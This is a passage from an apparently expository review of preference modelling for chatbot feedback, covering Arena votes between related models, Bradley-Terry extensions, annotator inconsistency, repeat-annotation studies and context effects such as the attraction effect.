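Two checks suggest that launch periods, when Arena shows new chatbots especially often, did not distort the comparison much. The multipliers hardly changed when each chatbot had a separate score for each week, and unrelated chatbots that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

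The 2025 data cover 53 newer chatbots but contain only about a thirteenth as many votes, and none of the three multipliers estimated from them is clearly above 1 on its own. Together, the multipliers differ from the Bradley-Terry prediction (*p* = 0.004, using pairs with at least 30 decisive votes). They are also consistent with the 2024 estimates, so this is a weak replication.

Voters call ties more often between related chatbots, in 44% of votes on version pairs and 43% on size pairs, compared with 35% on unrelated pairs. To avoid discarding these votes, Bakshi and colleagues fitted Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley-Terry model, which has a parameter for the tendency to tie. With all ties included, the multipliers for versions, sizes and the same company were 1.21, 1.23 and 1.13. Counting each tie as half a win for both sides gave 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The direction of the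 effect is the same however ties are handled, but its size is less certain than the main estimates suggest, especially for versions.

Near-copies also write alike, which may be why voters separate them so sharply. In the 2025 data, the multiplier rose by 12% for each standard deviation of wording similarity, and family labels added almost no information once wording similarity was accounted for. In a smaller set of 2024 votes that included the answers, similar formatting was the best predictor of decisiveness, and the labels still added information. In both datasets, similar meaning predicted decisiveness less well than similar wording or formatting. These are correlations, and chatbots that write alike may also receive similar prompts.

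### What the correction is worth

Correcting for family relations hardly changes the leaderboard. On the 2024 log, the corrected scores have a rank correlation of 0.9999 with the ordinary ones. The largest change is eight points on Arena's scale, or about one percentage point of win probability in an even match, and no related pair swaps places. About 89% of votes are between unrelated chatbots, and these votes largely determine the ranking.

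The gain in predicting votes is also small. On held-out votes from 2024, the ordinary model with ties had an average loss of about 1.05 per vote, and the family correction lowered it by 0.00096, or roughly 0.1%. Nearly all of this came from predicting ties better. For models in the same family, the ordinary scores gave log-odds about 9% too close to even, and adding only the multipliers cut this error to about 4%.

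In a stricter test, Bakshi and colleagues checked whether the multipliers work for chatbots that did not exist when the multipliers were estimated. They kept the multipliers from the 2024 log fixed, scored the 2025 chatbots using only votes between unrelated chatbots, and predicted the votes between related ones. The loss in predicting the winner fell by 0.00014 per vote, but the interval ran from a fall of 0.0017 to a rise of 0.0029, so the test is inconclusive. The fixed multipliers also tended to overcorrect, making the predicted odds between related chatbots too lopsided.

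Log loss is not very sensitive to these errors, though. Between related models, a 10% error in the log-odds typically moves the predicted win rate by only about one percentage point. An error that small could still matter to a company deciding whether to replace a chatbot with a new version. In simulations based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes between two versions estimated their win rate to within three points. When the new version's votes came from unrelated opponents, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes there were. The company would do better to compare the two versions directly than to use a richer formula.

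### Noise, people or prompts

It is unclear from the votes why voters separate relatives so sharply. Correlated noise within each vote could produce this pattern, but so could differences between people, as in the mixed logit example. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, found a similar ambiguity in a snack experiment. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over Fruit Snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over Fruit Snacks only 61% of the time. If each snack had one score, KitKat should have beaten Fruit Snacks at least as often as it beat M&M's.

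Si shows that people with fixed rankings could have produced exactly the same percentages, even if they found it no harder to compare chocolate with fruit than to compare two chocolates. About 58% would rank KitKat first, M&M's second and Fruit Snacks third, and most of the others would rank Fruit Snacks first. Differences between people were enough to explain the departures from a single score in this experiment and in another where people judged how similar images were. Each Arena visitor cast too few votes for an analyst to rule out the same explanation there.

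Differences between prompts could also explain the effect, in which case it might not carry over to reward models. If the two halves in the mixed logit example were prompts instead of visitors, with long answers suiting one half and short answers the other, one score per answer would perfectly predict the votes on any single prompt. The product rule would fail only if an analyst gave each chatbot one score for all prompts. A reward model scores an answer to a particular prompt, so this failure would not arise.

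Bakshi and colleagues partly tested this by sorting prompts into 20 topics and giving each chatbot a separate score for each topic. The multipliers did not shrink, but prompts within a topic still vary a lot.

If the noise is instead correlated within each vote, reward models could be affected more than leaderboards, because annotators often compare two answers from the same chatbot to the same prompt. These can be even more alike than answers from two versions. Bakshi and colleagues tested for this effect in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Pairs of summaries from the same system had a multiplier of 1.17 (interval 1.08 to 1.24), but the multiplier was only 1.02 in the part of the data that the original researchers had used to train their reward models. Judgements also became less decisive as summaries became more similar in meaning, the reverse of the pattern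 on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues consider the test inconclusive, so there is no good evidence yet that reward models need this correction.

### Limited attention

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, also gives each pair its own multiplier, but explains it by how closely people look. In this model, the log-odds that A beats B are

η + β(*a* − *b*),

where *a* and *b* are the values a person would assign after careful thought. The multiplier β is higher when the comparison gets more attention, and η covers habits such as favouring the answer on the left. If people split evenly, the two answers may be equally good. But one may also be much better in a way that few people notice, for instance because the other contains a subtle error.

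Uneven attention can make a Bradley-Terry model rank options in the wrong order even when the majority picks the better option in every pair. In an example from Xing, A is better than B, and B is better than C. A beats each of the others in about 60% of votes, while B beats C in 88% because the difference is obvious. A's win rates add up to 120%, and B's add up to 128% (40% against A plus 88% against C). When all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted ranking follows these totals, so it puts B first.

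Collecting more votes would not fix the ranking, because votes show only the combined log-odds, not how much value, attention and habit each contribute. Inattention also increases the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better. That number grows with 1/β², where β measures attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples it.

Bakshi and colleagues read this account as making the wrong prediction for near-copies. If people have trouble telling two chatbots apart, β should be low and their votes less decisive than usual, but votes between related chatbots are more decisive. Xing does not derive a prediction for near-copies, however, and limited attention might work differently there. When two answers share a layout and most of their words, the remaining difference may be easier to spot. The 2025 votes fit this idea, since they were less decisive when the answers differed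 greatly in length.

Dropping ties could also hide inattention, since a voter who sees no difference can call a tie. But relatives still had multipliers above 1 when ties counted as half wins, so dropping ties can't be the whole explanation.

### Preferences that go in circles

Xing's model still assumes that people would put the answers in a consistent order if they thought carefully. Other researchers use models that allow cycles, in which a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C and a majority prefers C to A. A general preference model can represent cycles by giving each option several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, each option is an arrow on a flat surface, and the log-odds that A beats B are the product of the arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from A to B. If three arrows of length 1 are spaced 120 degrees apart, each option beats the next with log-odds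 of 0.87, or about 70% of the time.

This simple version cannot add a fourth option that beats all three, because an arrow beats only those less than half a turn away in one direction, and the three arrows don't all fit within half a turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that no fixed number of dimensions is enough for every possible cycle. They therefore add an ordinary score to the cyclic part. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, this hybrid did better than either part alone, with a gain of 1.23% for reward models built on the small language model Gemma-2B-it.

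To see whether Arena votes contain cycles, Xing analysed 15,001 decisive votes on 74 pairs of chatbots. Under the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot one score, the log-odds around any loop of chatbots add up to zero. The best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds unexplained, whereas chance alone would leave about 2.5%. A gap this large would be unlikely if the model were true (*p* = 0.008), but the evidence was weaker when ties counted as half wins (*p* = 0.06).

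This departure from the Bradley-Terry model can arise even if nobody has circular preferences. Pooling people or prompts can break the product rule, and so can more decisive choices between near-copies. The departure is also very small. After a rough allowance for chance, Xing estimates that using one score per chatbot increases the loss by 0.0013 bits per vote, or about 0.0009 in the units used above.

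Bakshi and colleagues found almost no practical benefit from more flexible choice models. They fitted a general preference model with four numbers per chatbot, a model of correlations between chatbots, and a model with a separate multiplier for each pair. These lowered the average loss on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, and they did worse than the ordinary model on pairs left out of the fitting. The family correction, with only six extra parameters, did better in every test. Huang and colleagues' gain comes from scoring individual answers, so that setting may contain cycles that disappear when an analyst averages over a chatbot's answers.

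### What pairs cannot reveal

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that pairwise comparisons cannot determine the correlations in a probit model with free correlations and three or more options, even with unlimited data. For example, if all options have equal scores, votes split evenly on every pair whatever the correlations are.

The problem is general because, with *n* options, the model always has *n* − 2 more unknowns than there are win rates. With three options, for example, there are three win rates. The model has five unknowns, made up of two gaps between scores and three variances, one for the difference in noise within each pair. Only the ratio of scores to noise affects the win rates, which removes one unknown and leaves four.

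Bakshi and colleagues could estimate decisiveness because they assumed that all pairs with the same family relation share one multiplier. Even so, they could measure the correlation between related chatbots only relative to that between unrelated ones. The multiplier of 1.37 implies a correlation of 0.47 between versions if unrelated chatbots are uncorrelated, but 0.63 if their correlation is 0.3.

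Asking people to choose the best of three options supplies the missing information. Suppose A, B and C have equal scores and equally variable noise, and only the noise in A and B may be correlated. With no correlation, people choose each option a third of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they choose C about 38% of the time, and C's share approaches half as A and B become identical. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that, in general, choices among three options determine all the scores and correlations, apart from the arbitrary zero point and scale.

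They also give a method whose data needs grow roughly with the square of the number of options, which is close to the best possible. But the proven bound on those needs is of little practical use because it grows with the inverse 24th power of the probability of the rarest ranking of any three options. Halving that probability multiplies the bound by nearly 17 million.

The benefits were modest on real data. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested models on people's rankings of sushi and ratings of jokes and films. Given someone's ranking of four items, the models predicted which of two others the person preferred. In one sushi dataset, a probit model fitted to choices among three items was right 68% of the time, compared with 66% for a model without correlations. The two were about equally accurate for jokes and films.

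The correlations mattered more for choosing a varied menu. When used to pick the best two kinds of sushi, the model without correlations selected fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which appeal to much the same people. The probit model selected ordinary tuna and sea urchin, and more people found their favourite on that menu. A developer who shows users two alternative answers faces a similar choice, but would have to predict the correlations from the text because most answers are new.

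### Hidden groups of annotators

Pairwise comparisons also hide groups of people with opposite tastes. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that a mixed logit model cannot recover the distribution of tastes if each person compares only one pair.

Suppose half of the annotators like long answers and the other half dislike them just as strongly. A short, a medium and a long answer have length values of −1, 0 and 1, and the two groups give length weights of 2 and −2. Every pair of answers then splits evenly, as it would if nobody cared about length. But when annotators choose among all three, the short and long answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets only 12%, whereas each would get a third if the annotators were indifferent.

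One choice among three per person is therefore enough in principle, even without knowing who belongs to which group. The proof assumes unlimited annotators, enough variety in the answers, and scores that are weighted sums of known features. Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a method for developers who have several choices from each annotator. It estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each group, trains a separate chatbot for each group, and repeats both steps. It then combines the chatbots into one that keeps the worst-off group's loss as small as possible.

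*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what developers can learn without assuming a particular formula. An even split in anonymous votes may come from annotators who waver or from annotators with settled but opposite tastes. Some annotators may also have no preference and click at random because the screen requires a choice. Developers cannot distinguish these cases using anonymous votes, but they can if they make two changes to how they collect feedback.

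Letting people abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same person the same question twice separates wavering from settled tastes. If two people disagree with each other more often than one person's two answers differ, the excess measures how much of the disagreement comes from settled tastes. Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and annotators who remember their first answer may repeat it to be consistent.

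Asking people to choose among three answers avoids the memory problem, but the proofs by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues and by Chidambaram and colleagues both require that a third answer leave people's utilities for the other two unchanged. An attraction effect, in which the third answer makes one of the others look better, would violate this assumption. The share of people choosing each answer would then shift for a reason that neither model includes, and a developer could mistake the shift for a correlation or a hidden group of annotators.

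## The view that people form preferences while answering

Both earlier views assume that annotators already prefer one answer to another, and differ only over which formula recovers those preferences. On a third view, people often have no preference until someone asks, and then form one from whatever the question draws their attention to. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. If much of the feedback is like this, arguing about formulas is premature, because the fitted scores would partly reflect how and when people were asked, not just the answers they compared.

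Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, drawing on sixty years of research on surveys and judgement. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a chatbot with a reward model.) They accept that people often have real preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better. But they want developers to check whether people's responses reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine those responses.

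### Survey answers and gambles

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse compared people's answers to the same political questions at different times. On several issues, the answers correlated so weakly that many people seemed to have answered at random. They had no opinion but gave an answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. These answers are called non-attitudes. Later researchers found that the distribution of answers changed greatly when a survey offered a "don't know" option.

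In 1971, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people can rank two gambles differently depending on how they are asked. One gamble gave a good chance of a small win, and the other gave a small chance of a large win. People often chose the first but put a higher price on the second, a pattern called preference reversal. A model with one score per gamble can't explain a systematic reversal by adding noise, because the scores themselves would have to change with the question.

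Slovic argued in 1995 that people build a judgement from the considerations that seem relevant at the time, rather than carrying a complete ranking of options in their heads, and that different questions bring different considerations to mind. Asking people for a price, for example, may make them think more about the money they could win.

Developers also have to decide how to ask people for feedback. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both ratings and direct comparisons of the same chatbot answers. In 58% of 500 pairs, the human ratings and comparisons differed on which answer was better or whether the two were equal. In some cases, annotators gave the denser answer a higher rating but preferred the more accurate one in a comparison.

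Many of these disagreements aren't reversals, however, because they include cases where an annotator gave both answers the same rating, such as 6 out of 7, and the comparison favoured one of them. Some of the rest may be ordinary disagreement between people, whereas Lichtenstein and Slovic's participants contradicted themselves. Even when everyone made direct comparisons, a fourth annotator agreed with the majority of three others only 63% of the time, with half credit if just one side called a tie.

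The way people were asked to judge answers also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on comparisons and another on ratings, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of several answers. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model raised the original chatbot's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people rated answers, the gains were 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained model.

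A question can also mean different things to different people. Psychologists who design tests look for measurement invariance, meaning that a question measures the same thing in every group that answers it. The political scientist Hakeem Jefferson has examined whether the usual scale from liberal to conservative is valid among Black Americans. In AI feedback, one annotator might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. They would disagree about many answers, but each would give the same ratings if asked again, so repeating the question can't reveal the problem. Interviewing the annotators might. The remedy would be to clarify the instructions rather than build a separate chatbot for each annotator.

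### Inconsistent ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four categories, each with its own treatment. The examples in the table come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. In each example, one annotator rated the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The counts cover 44 such cases, which the researchers classified by hand.

| Category | Meaning | Example ratings | Cases | Suggested treatment |
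|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference behind the rating | A polite reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement built from whatever is salient | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | An answer that only repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
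| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps an unsettled one | An answer agreeing with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training and allow for disagreement |

To see how common inconsistency is, the researchers looked for pairs of similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. They measured similarity with a language model that turns text into numbers. In PRISM, 136 of 683 similar pairs (20%) had scores that far apart. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were, 240 of 673 did (36%).

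These rates overstate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator gave different scores to different texts, which may have been reasonable. In an appendix, Ghafouri and colleagues also count 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. They don't explain why these figures differ from the main ones.

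The 673 PluriHarms observations come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of these pairs, the researchers themselves judged one prompt to be more harmful. For example, in a pair about school records, one prompt was about grades and the other was about personal details more broadly. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 "inconsistencies" were cases where an annotator scored the more harmful prompt over 15 points higher, as the researchers expected.

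Each of the 44 cases in the table involves a repeat of the same prompt, answer and chatbot, so these cases are better evidence that ratings can be unstable. But the researchers selected them from pairs whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, and they don't report how many exact repeats received steady ratings. The 25 non-attitudes are therefore 57% of a set chosen for inconsistency, and the share in ordinary feedback could be far lower. The conversation before the repeated exchange may also have differed.

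The classification depends on judgement too. All 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic messages were classified as non-attitudes, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that their categories are meaningful. But they had treated generic content as one mark of a non-attitude, which partly determined this result.

Three of the PluriHarms pairs are a cleaner test because the researchers considered the two prompts in each pair equivalent. Annotators scored the two prompts within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. In one pair, both prompts asked how to manipulate the boron in a nuclear reactor while bypassing its safety systems. One annotator rated the first prompt 100 and the second 0.

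The average ratings of the reactor prompts also differed, at 80 and 65. Annotators may have reacted to superficial wording, or thought that the second prompt's stated aim, maximising power output, sounded less dangerous. In another pair, about finding security flaws in an app, 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, but the averages were 48 and 49. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, as random noise would.

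### Why steadier annotators were stricter

Ghafouri and colleagues also report a pattern in annotators' inconsistency, using a different measure. They had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator, they calculated how much the ratings varied within a theme and divided this by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means the ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so they weren't simply answering at random.

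Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other annotators. The correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared opinion, the two groups should have had similar averages.

The researchers report that removing the high-ratio annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful in 18.6% of cases. It is unclear how they calculated this figure. Their appendix describes a simulation with groups of five annotators, in which the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the groups contained only low-ratio annotators and for 11 when they contained only high-ratio ones.

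A high ratio may also reflect careful judgement. Suppose a theme contains several prompts about cruelty to animals, some much more graphic than others. One annotator gives them all 100, while another gives the milder ones 40 and the worst ones 100. The first annotator's ratings don't vary within the theme, so their ratio is zero. The second has a higher ratio despite never contradicting themselves. Strict annotators are more likely to give every prompt in a theme the top rating, which could explain some of the link between steadiness and severity.

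If so, filtering would remove people who draw finer distinctions or tolerate more, and the resulting safety labels would be stricter but no more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that filtering or reweighting annotators on this basis improves a reward model.

### Asking the same people again

The most direct test is to give people the same two answers twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which participants compared two answers to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one written with access to their personal memories and one without. Ten participants returned three days later and repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 comparisons, or 68%.

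People who had called an answer "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74%), compared with 17 of 29 (59%) for "slightly better". This is consistent with stronger preferences being more stable, but a difference this large could easily arise by chance in so small a sample. The overall rate also has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points. The researchers had picked pairs of answers that differed substantially, so agreement might be lower for ordinary pairs.

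An agreement rate of 68% may sound low for a choice model, but it is compatible with one. If someone picks their usual favourite with probability *p* each time, independently, they make the same choice twice with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)².

Agreement equals 0.68 when *p* is 0.8. A Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of about 1.4 would produce the same agreement. Under that model, even a perfect reward model could predict only 80% of these choices.

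No larger study appears to have asked the same people to compare the same chatbot answers twice, and researchers seldom repeat other kinds of annotation either. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with themselves.

Abercrombie and colleagues also asked 16 annotators to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart, in four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. Annotators repeated their own label 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. By the comparison that Saravanan and colleagues proposed, disagreement between people (33.3%) was only 7.5 percentage points higher than disagreement within one person (25.8%). Most of the disagreement between people could therefore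 have come from individuals changing their own answers. However, the texts were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed about them, so labels for typical texts may be more stable.

Every annotator agreed with themselves between 67.5% and 81.5% of the time, so careless individuals don't explain the result. Replacing people with language models would not solve the problem either. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most reliable model on a benchmark of chatbot answers gave the same judgement in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

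Larger repeat studies exist for moral choices. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney, repeating some pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. The 82 participants in their second study made their usual choice about 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs. After each choice, participants could confirm it or go back. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, so misclicks probably explain little of the instability.

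Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study and analysed answers from 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The 20% figure corresponds to a *p* of 0.8, the value implied by the repeated chatbot comparisons. As a Bradley-Terry model predicts, choices were less stable when the model, fitted to the person's other answers, gave the two patients similar scores.

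Some people's priorities also seemed to shift. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and found that models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. In the least stable group of 153 people, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate the more questions had passed since that session. Random noise around fixed scores would lower accuracy from the start but wouldn't make it decline over time.

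Other participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they cared about. A developer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness and learn from changes caused by clearer preferences, but can't tell from the choices alone which kind occurred.

### What choice models can absorb

Defenders of choice models can reply that random utility already allows people to change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that if someone picks A over B in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to treat this as a weak preference and train on it. But they object that the model doesn't distinguish this person from someone with no preference, or from someone whose answers depend on wording or the order of the options.

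People with no preference do limited damage to a ranking if they click at random. Suppose 30% of annotators do so, while the rest pick A over B 80% of the time. A then gets 71% of the votes, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1.39 to 0.90, but A still ranks first. The risk is greater when the share of random clicks varies from pair to pair. This acts like uneven attention, which Xing showed can make the Bradley-Terry model put options in the wrong order.

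Systematic reactions to wording are harder to deal with, because they don't average out. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, the researchers repeatedly split their human judgements into random halves. The overall preferences in the two halves matched closely, with a reliability of about 0.97, so pooled feedback can be very stable even if individuals waver. But both halves used the same interface and texts, so a reaction to wording that annotators shared would have appeared in both.

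Another reply is that richer models can account for the inconsistency, for instance by giving each annotator their own level of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the errors in PluriHarms lean towards leniency, which doesn't fit random noise around a shared opinion. This is a good objection to the claim that errors cancel, provided their ratio measures inconsistency, but it is weaker against richer models. A model that gives each annotator both a level of strictness and a level of noise could easily fit the pattern by treating lenient annotators as noisier. Its fit wouldn't show whether those annotators were careless or more tolerant, so the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give them.

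Leniency also matters less for paired comparisons. An annotator who scores every answer 13 points lower than a colleague may still put the answers in the same order, in which case a reward model trained on pairs would learn the same thing from both. The directional result therefore matters mainly for safety labels that depend on a cutoff. Unstable annotators would still skew paired comparisons if they favoured a particular kind of answer, such as longer or less cautious ones, but ratings of how harmful prompts are can't show whether they do.

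The reply that holds up best against the directional finding is that clear differences produce stable choices. The kidney studies support it, and Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons conflicted more often when annotators saw the two answers as close in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept it. But it gives little reason to trust choices in close comparisons or on disputed values. Even when people in the repeated chatbot comparisons had called one answer much better, they did not choose it again about a quarter of the time.

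Developers could measure the problem in their own data fairly cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 judgements adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. If annotators gave the same answer both times in around 68% of cases, those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the overall rate to within about four percentage points.

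Judging individual annotators takes more data. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but the margin of error would still be 20 points or more, too wide to justify excluding someone whose agreement is only somewhat low. To detect reactions to wording, developers would also need to show people reworded versions of the same item and check that the rewording hadn't changed the meaning.

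## Do context effects reach chatbot feedback?

If people form a preference while choosing, the other answers on the screen may influence it. The best-known evidence is the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly worse option leads more people to choose the option it resembles. If this effect occurs in chatbot feedback, it would undermine the proposed methods for finding correlations or hidden groups in choices among three answers. But most demonstrations of the effect use products described by two numbers, and it often disappears when the same products are described in another way.

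### The original experiment

Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, gave 153 business students choices in six categories, including beer, cars and restaurants. For example, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50 out of 100, while another cost $2.60 and was rated 70. Some students also saw a decoy, such as a third six-pack that cost $1.80 and was rated 40. The decoy was plainly worse than the first beer, called the target, but cheaper than the second.

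Adding a decoy raised the target's share by 9.2 percentage points on average, although only about 2% of choices went to the decoy. This increase is the strong form of the effect, which no random utility model with fixed utilities can produce.

The effect was smaller when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target won 56% of choices with a decoy present and 53% without one. Many students also changed their minds for other reasons. In 541 cases, a student chose one of the two main options both times, and in 109 of those the student switched between them. The decoy could explain 69 of these switches, but the other 40 went the opposite way.

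Huber and colleagues suggested that a decoy changes how people see the numbers. If two options are rated 50 and 70, the gap of 20 covers the whole range. Adding a decoy rated 40 widens the range to 30, so the same gap covers only two thirds of it. Decoys that widened the range raised the target's share by 13 points. But decoys that widened it twice as far worked no better, so the wider range can't be the full explanation.

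### Numbers, words and pictures

In 2014, the *Journal of Marketing Research* published two large collections of attempts to produce the effect. One of them, *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), tested it with drinks that people tasted, tissues they touched, photographs of hotel rooms and many other options. The participants ranged from university students to picnickers at a Fourth of July celebration.

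| How the options appeared | Tests | Significant attraction effects |
|---|---|---|
| Every attribute as a number | 5 | 4 |
| Every attribute as a number, plus a picture or description | 5 | 2 |
| At least one attribute experienced, pictured or described without a number | 27 | 0 |

Some of these tests were small, so a few could have missed a real effect. The most informative ones changed only the format. In one, people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, and the decoy was a 23% chance of $507. When the chances appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the $516 gamble's share of choices from 14% to 28%. When they appeared as shaded parts of a wheel, that share was 24% without the decoy and 26% with it.

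People seem to have noticed that the pictured decoy was worse. In a second pair of gambles, hardly anyone chose the decoy in either format. In a follow-up, people estimated the pictured chances at 71% and 28% on average, close to the true values of 73% and 28%.

Frederick and colleagues' tests with frozen orange juice come closer to chatbot answers, because one of them described quality in words. The target cost $1.20 a can, and its competitor cost $2.00. The decoy was slightly cheaper than the target but much worse. When the target had a quality rating of 50, the competitor 70 and the decoy 30, adding the decoy raised the target's share from 26% to 56%. A separate test kept the prices but replaced the ratings with descriptions, such as "slight flavor of fermented oranges" for the decoy. The target's share was then 26% without the decoy and 22% with it.

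The second collection, *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (Yang and Lynn, 2014), reports 91 attempts to produce the effect across 23 product classes. Only 11 produced a reliable effect, significantly fewer than expected given the studies' statistical power. When products were presented with meaningful verbal descriptions or pictures, the effect appeared no more often than chance would predict.

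Huber, Payne and Puto published a reply the same year. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (Valkanova and Yordanov, 2024) cites it for the claim that the effect reproduces consistently when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Most of the failures came from changing one of those features, so they are compatible with this claim.

*Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that people perceive as magnitudes, such as a bottle's volume, from qualitative ones, such as its colour. This difference may explain why only some visual experiments find the attraction effect. Changing the screen layout can also reverse the effect. It may vanish in more natural choices, judging by the title of *A Zero Attraction Effect in Naturalistic Choice* (Trendl, Stewart and Mullett, 2020).

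In the similarity effect, a new option takes its share mainly from the option most like it. Huber and colleagues already treated this effect as established in 1982, both for individuals and for whole markets. They cite a 1963 experiment in which people's choices among gambles departed from the proportional shares Luce's model predicts, but adding an option did not raise the share of any existing option.

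### What to expect from long answers

Readers have to judge for themselves how accurate or thorough a chatbot answer is, and they may notice different things in each answer. This makes answers more like the orange juice described in words than the beer with a rating. The attraction effect should therefore usually be weak or absent, although this is an inference from studies of consumer products.

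Length might be an exception, since readers can see how long a response is without reading it. A decoy that is longer than the target and obviously less useful could make the target's length seem reasonable.

Annotators can also end up comparing numbers they produced themselves, if a developer asks them to score each answer for accuracy and clarity before choosing the best one. In a similar test by Frederick and colleagues, people rated the picture quality of each television before choosing, and a decoy raised the target's share from 34% to 41%. But rating the options first produced no attraction effect with gambles or with the orange juice described in words, so the risk from scoring answers first is probably small.

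The compromise effect, in which people favour a middle option, requires only that people can see how the options are ordered, and readers can easily see which of three answers is of middle length. However, the orange juice test is some evidence against expecting the effect here. The decoy also made the target the middle option in price and in position on the page, but it did not lead people to choose the target more often when quality was described in words. The test covered only one product, and length may work differently from price.

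The similarity effect is the likeliest of the three, because two similar answers can split the vote without readers comparing any numbers.

A poor copy might also make the better one less appealing, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. In one of their studies, people tasted cherry and grape Kool-Aid, and some also tasted a watered-down grape version. The share choosing regular grape fell from 53% to 39% when the watered-down version was available. The fall was still borderline significant (*p* = 0.06) when the researchers counted choices of the weak drink as choices of grape. Similarly, an answer with an obvious mistake might make readers suspicious of a similar-looking answer. A developer can separate this effect from vote splitting by adding the two answers' votes together. Splitting alone would not lower their total below what the better answer gets without the copy.

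### Menus judged by language models

Bakshi and colleagues used language models as judges to test larger menus than Arena's. Eight models answered 200 English prompts from Arena. Four other models, from different companies, judged the answers 138,400 times, each time choosing the best of two or three.

The eight models included four pairs of related models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. On one menu, a judge saw answers from both models in a pair and from an unrelated model, the outsider. On the comparison menu, another unrelated model of similar strength replaced the second model in the pair. Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the odds of choosing the outsider over the first model in the pair to be the same on both menus. If a judge sometimes picks an answer by its position regardless of content, every answer's share moves towards a third on a menu of three, which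 would distort a comparison with a menu of two. Both menus therefore had three answers.

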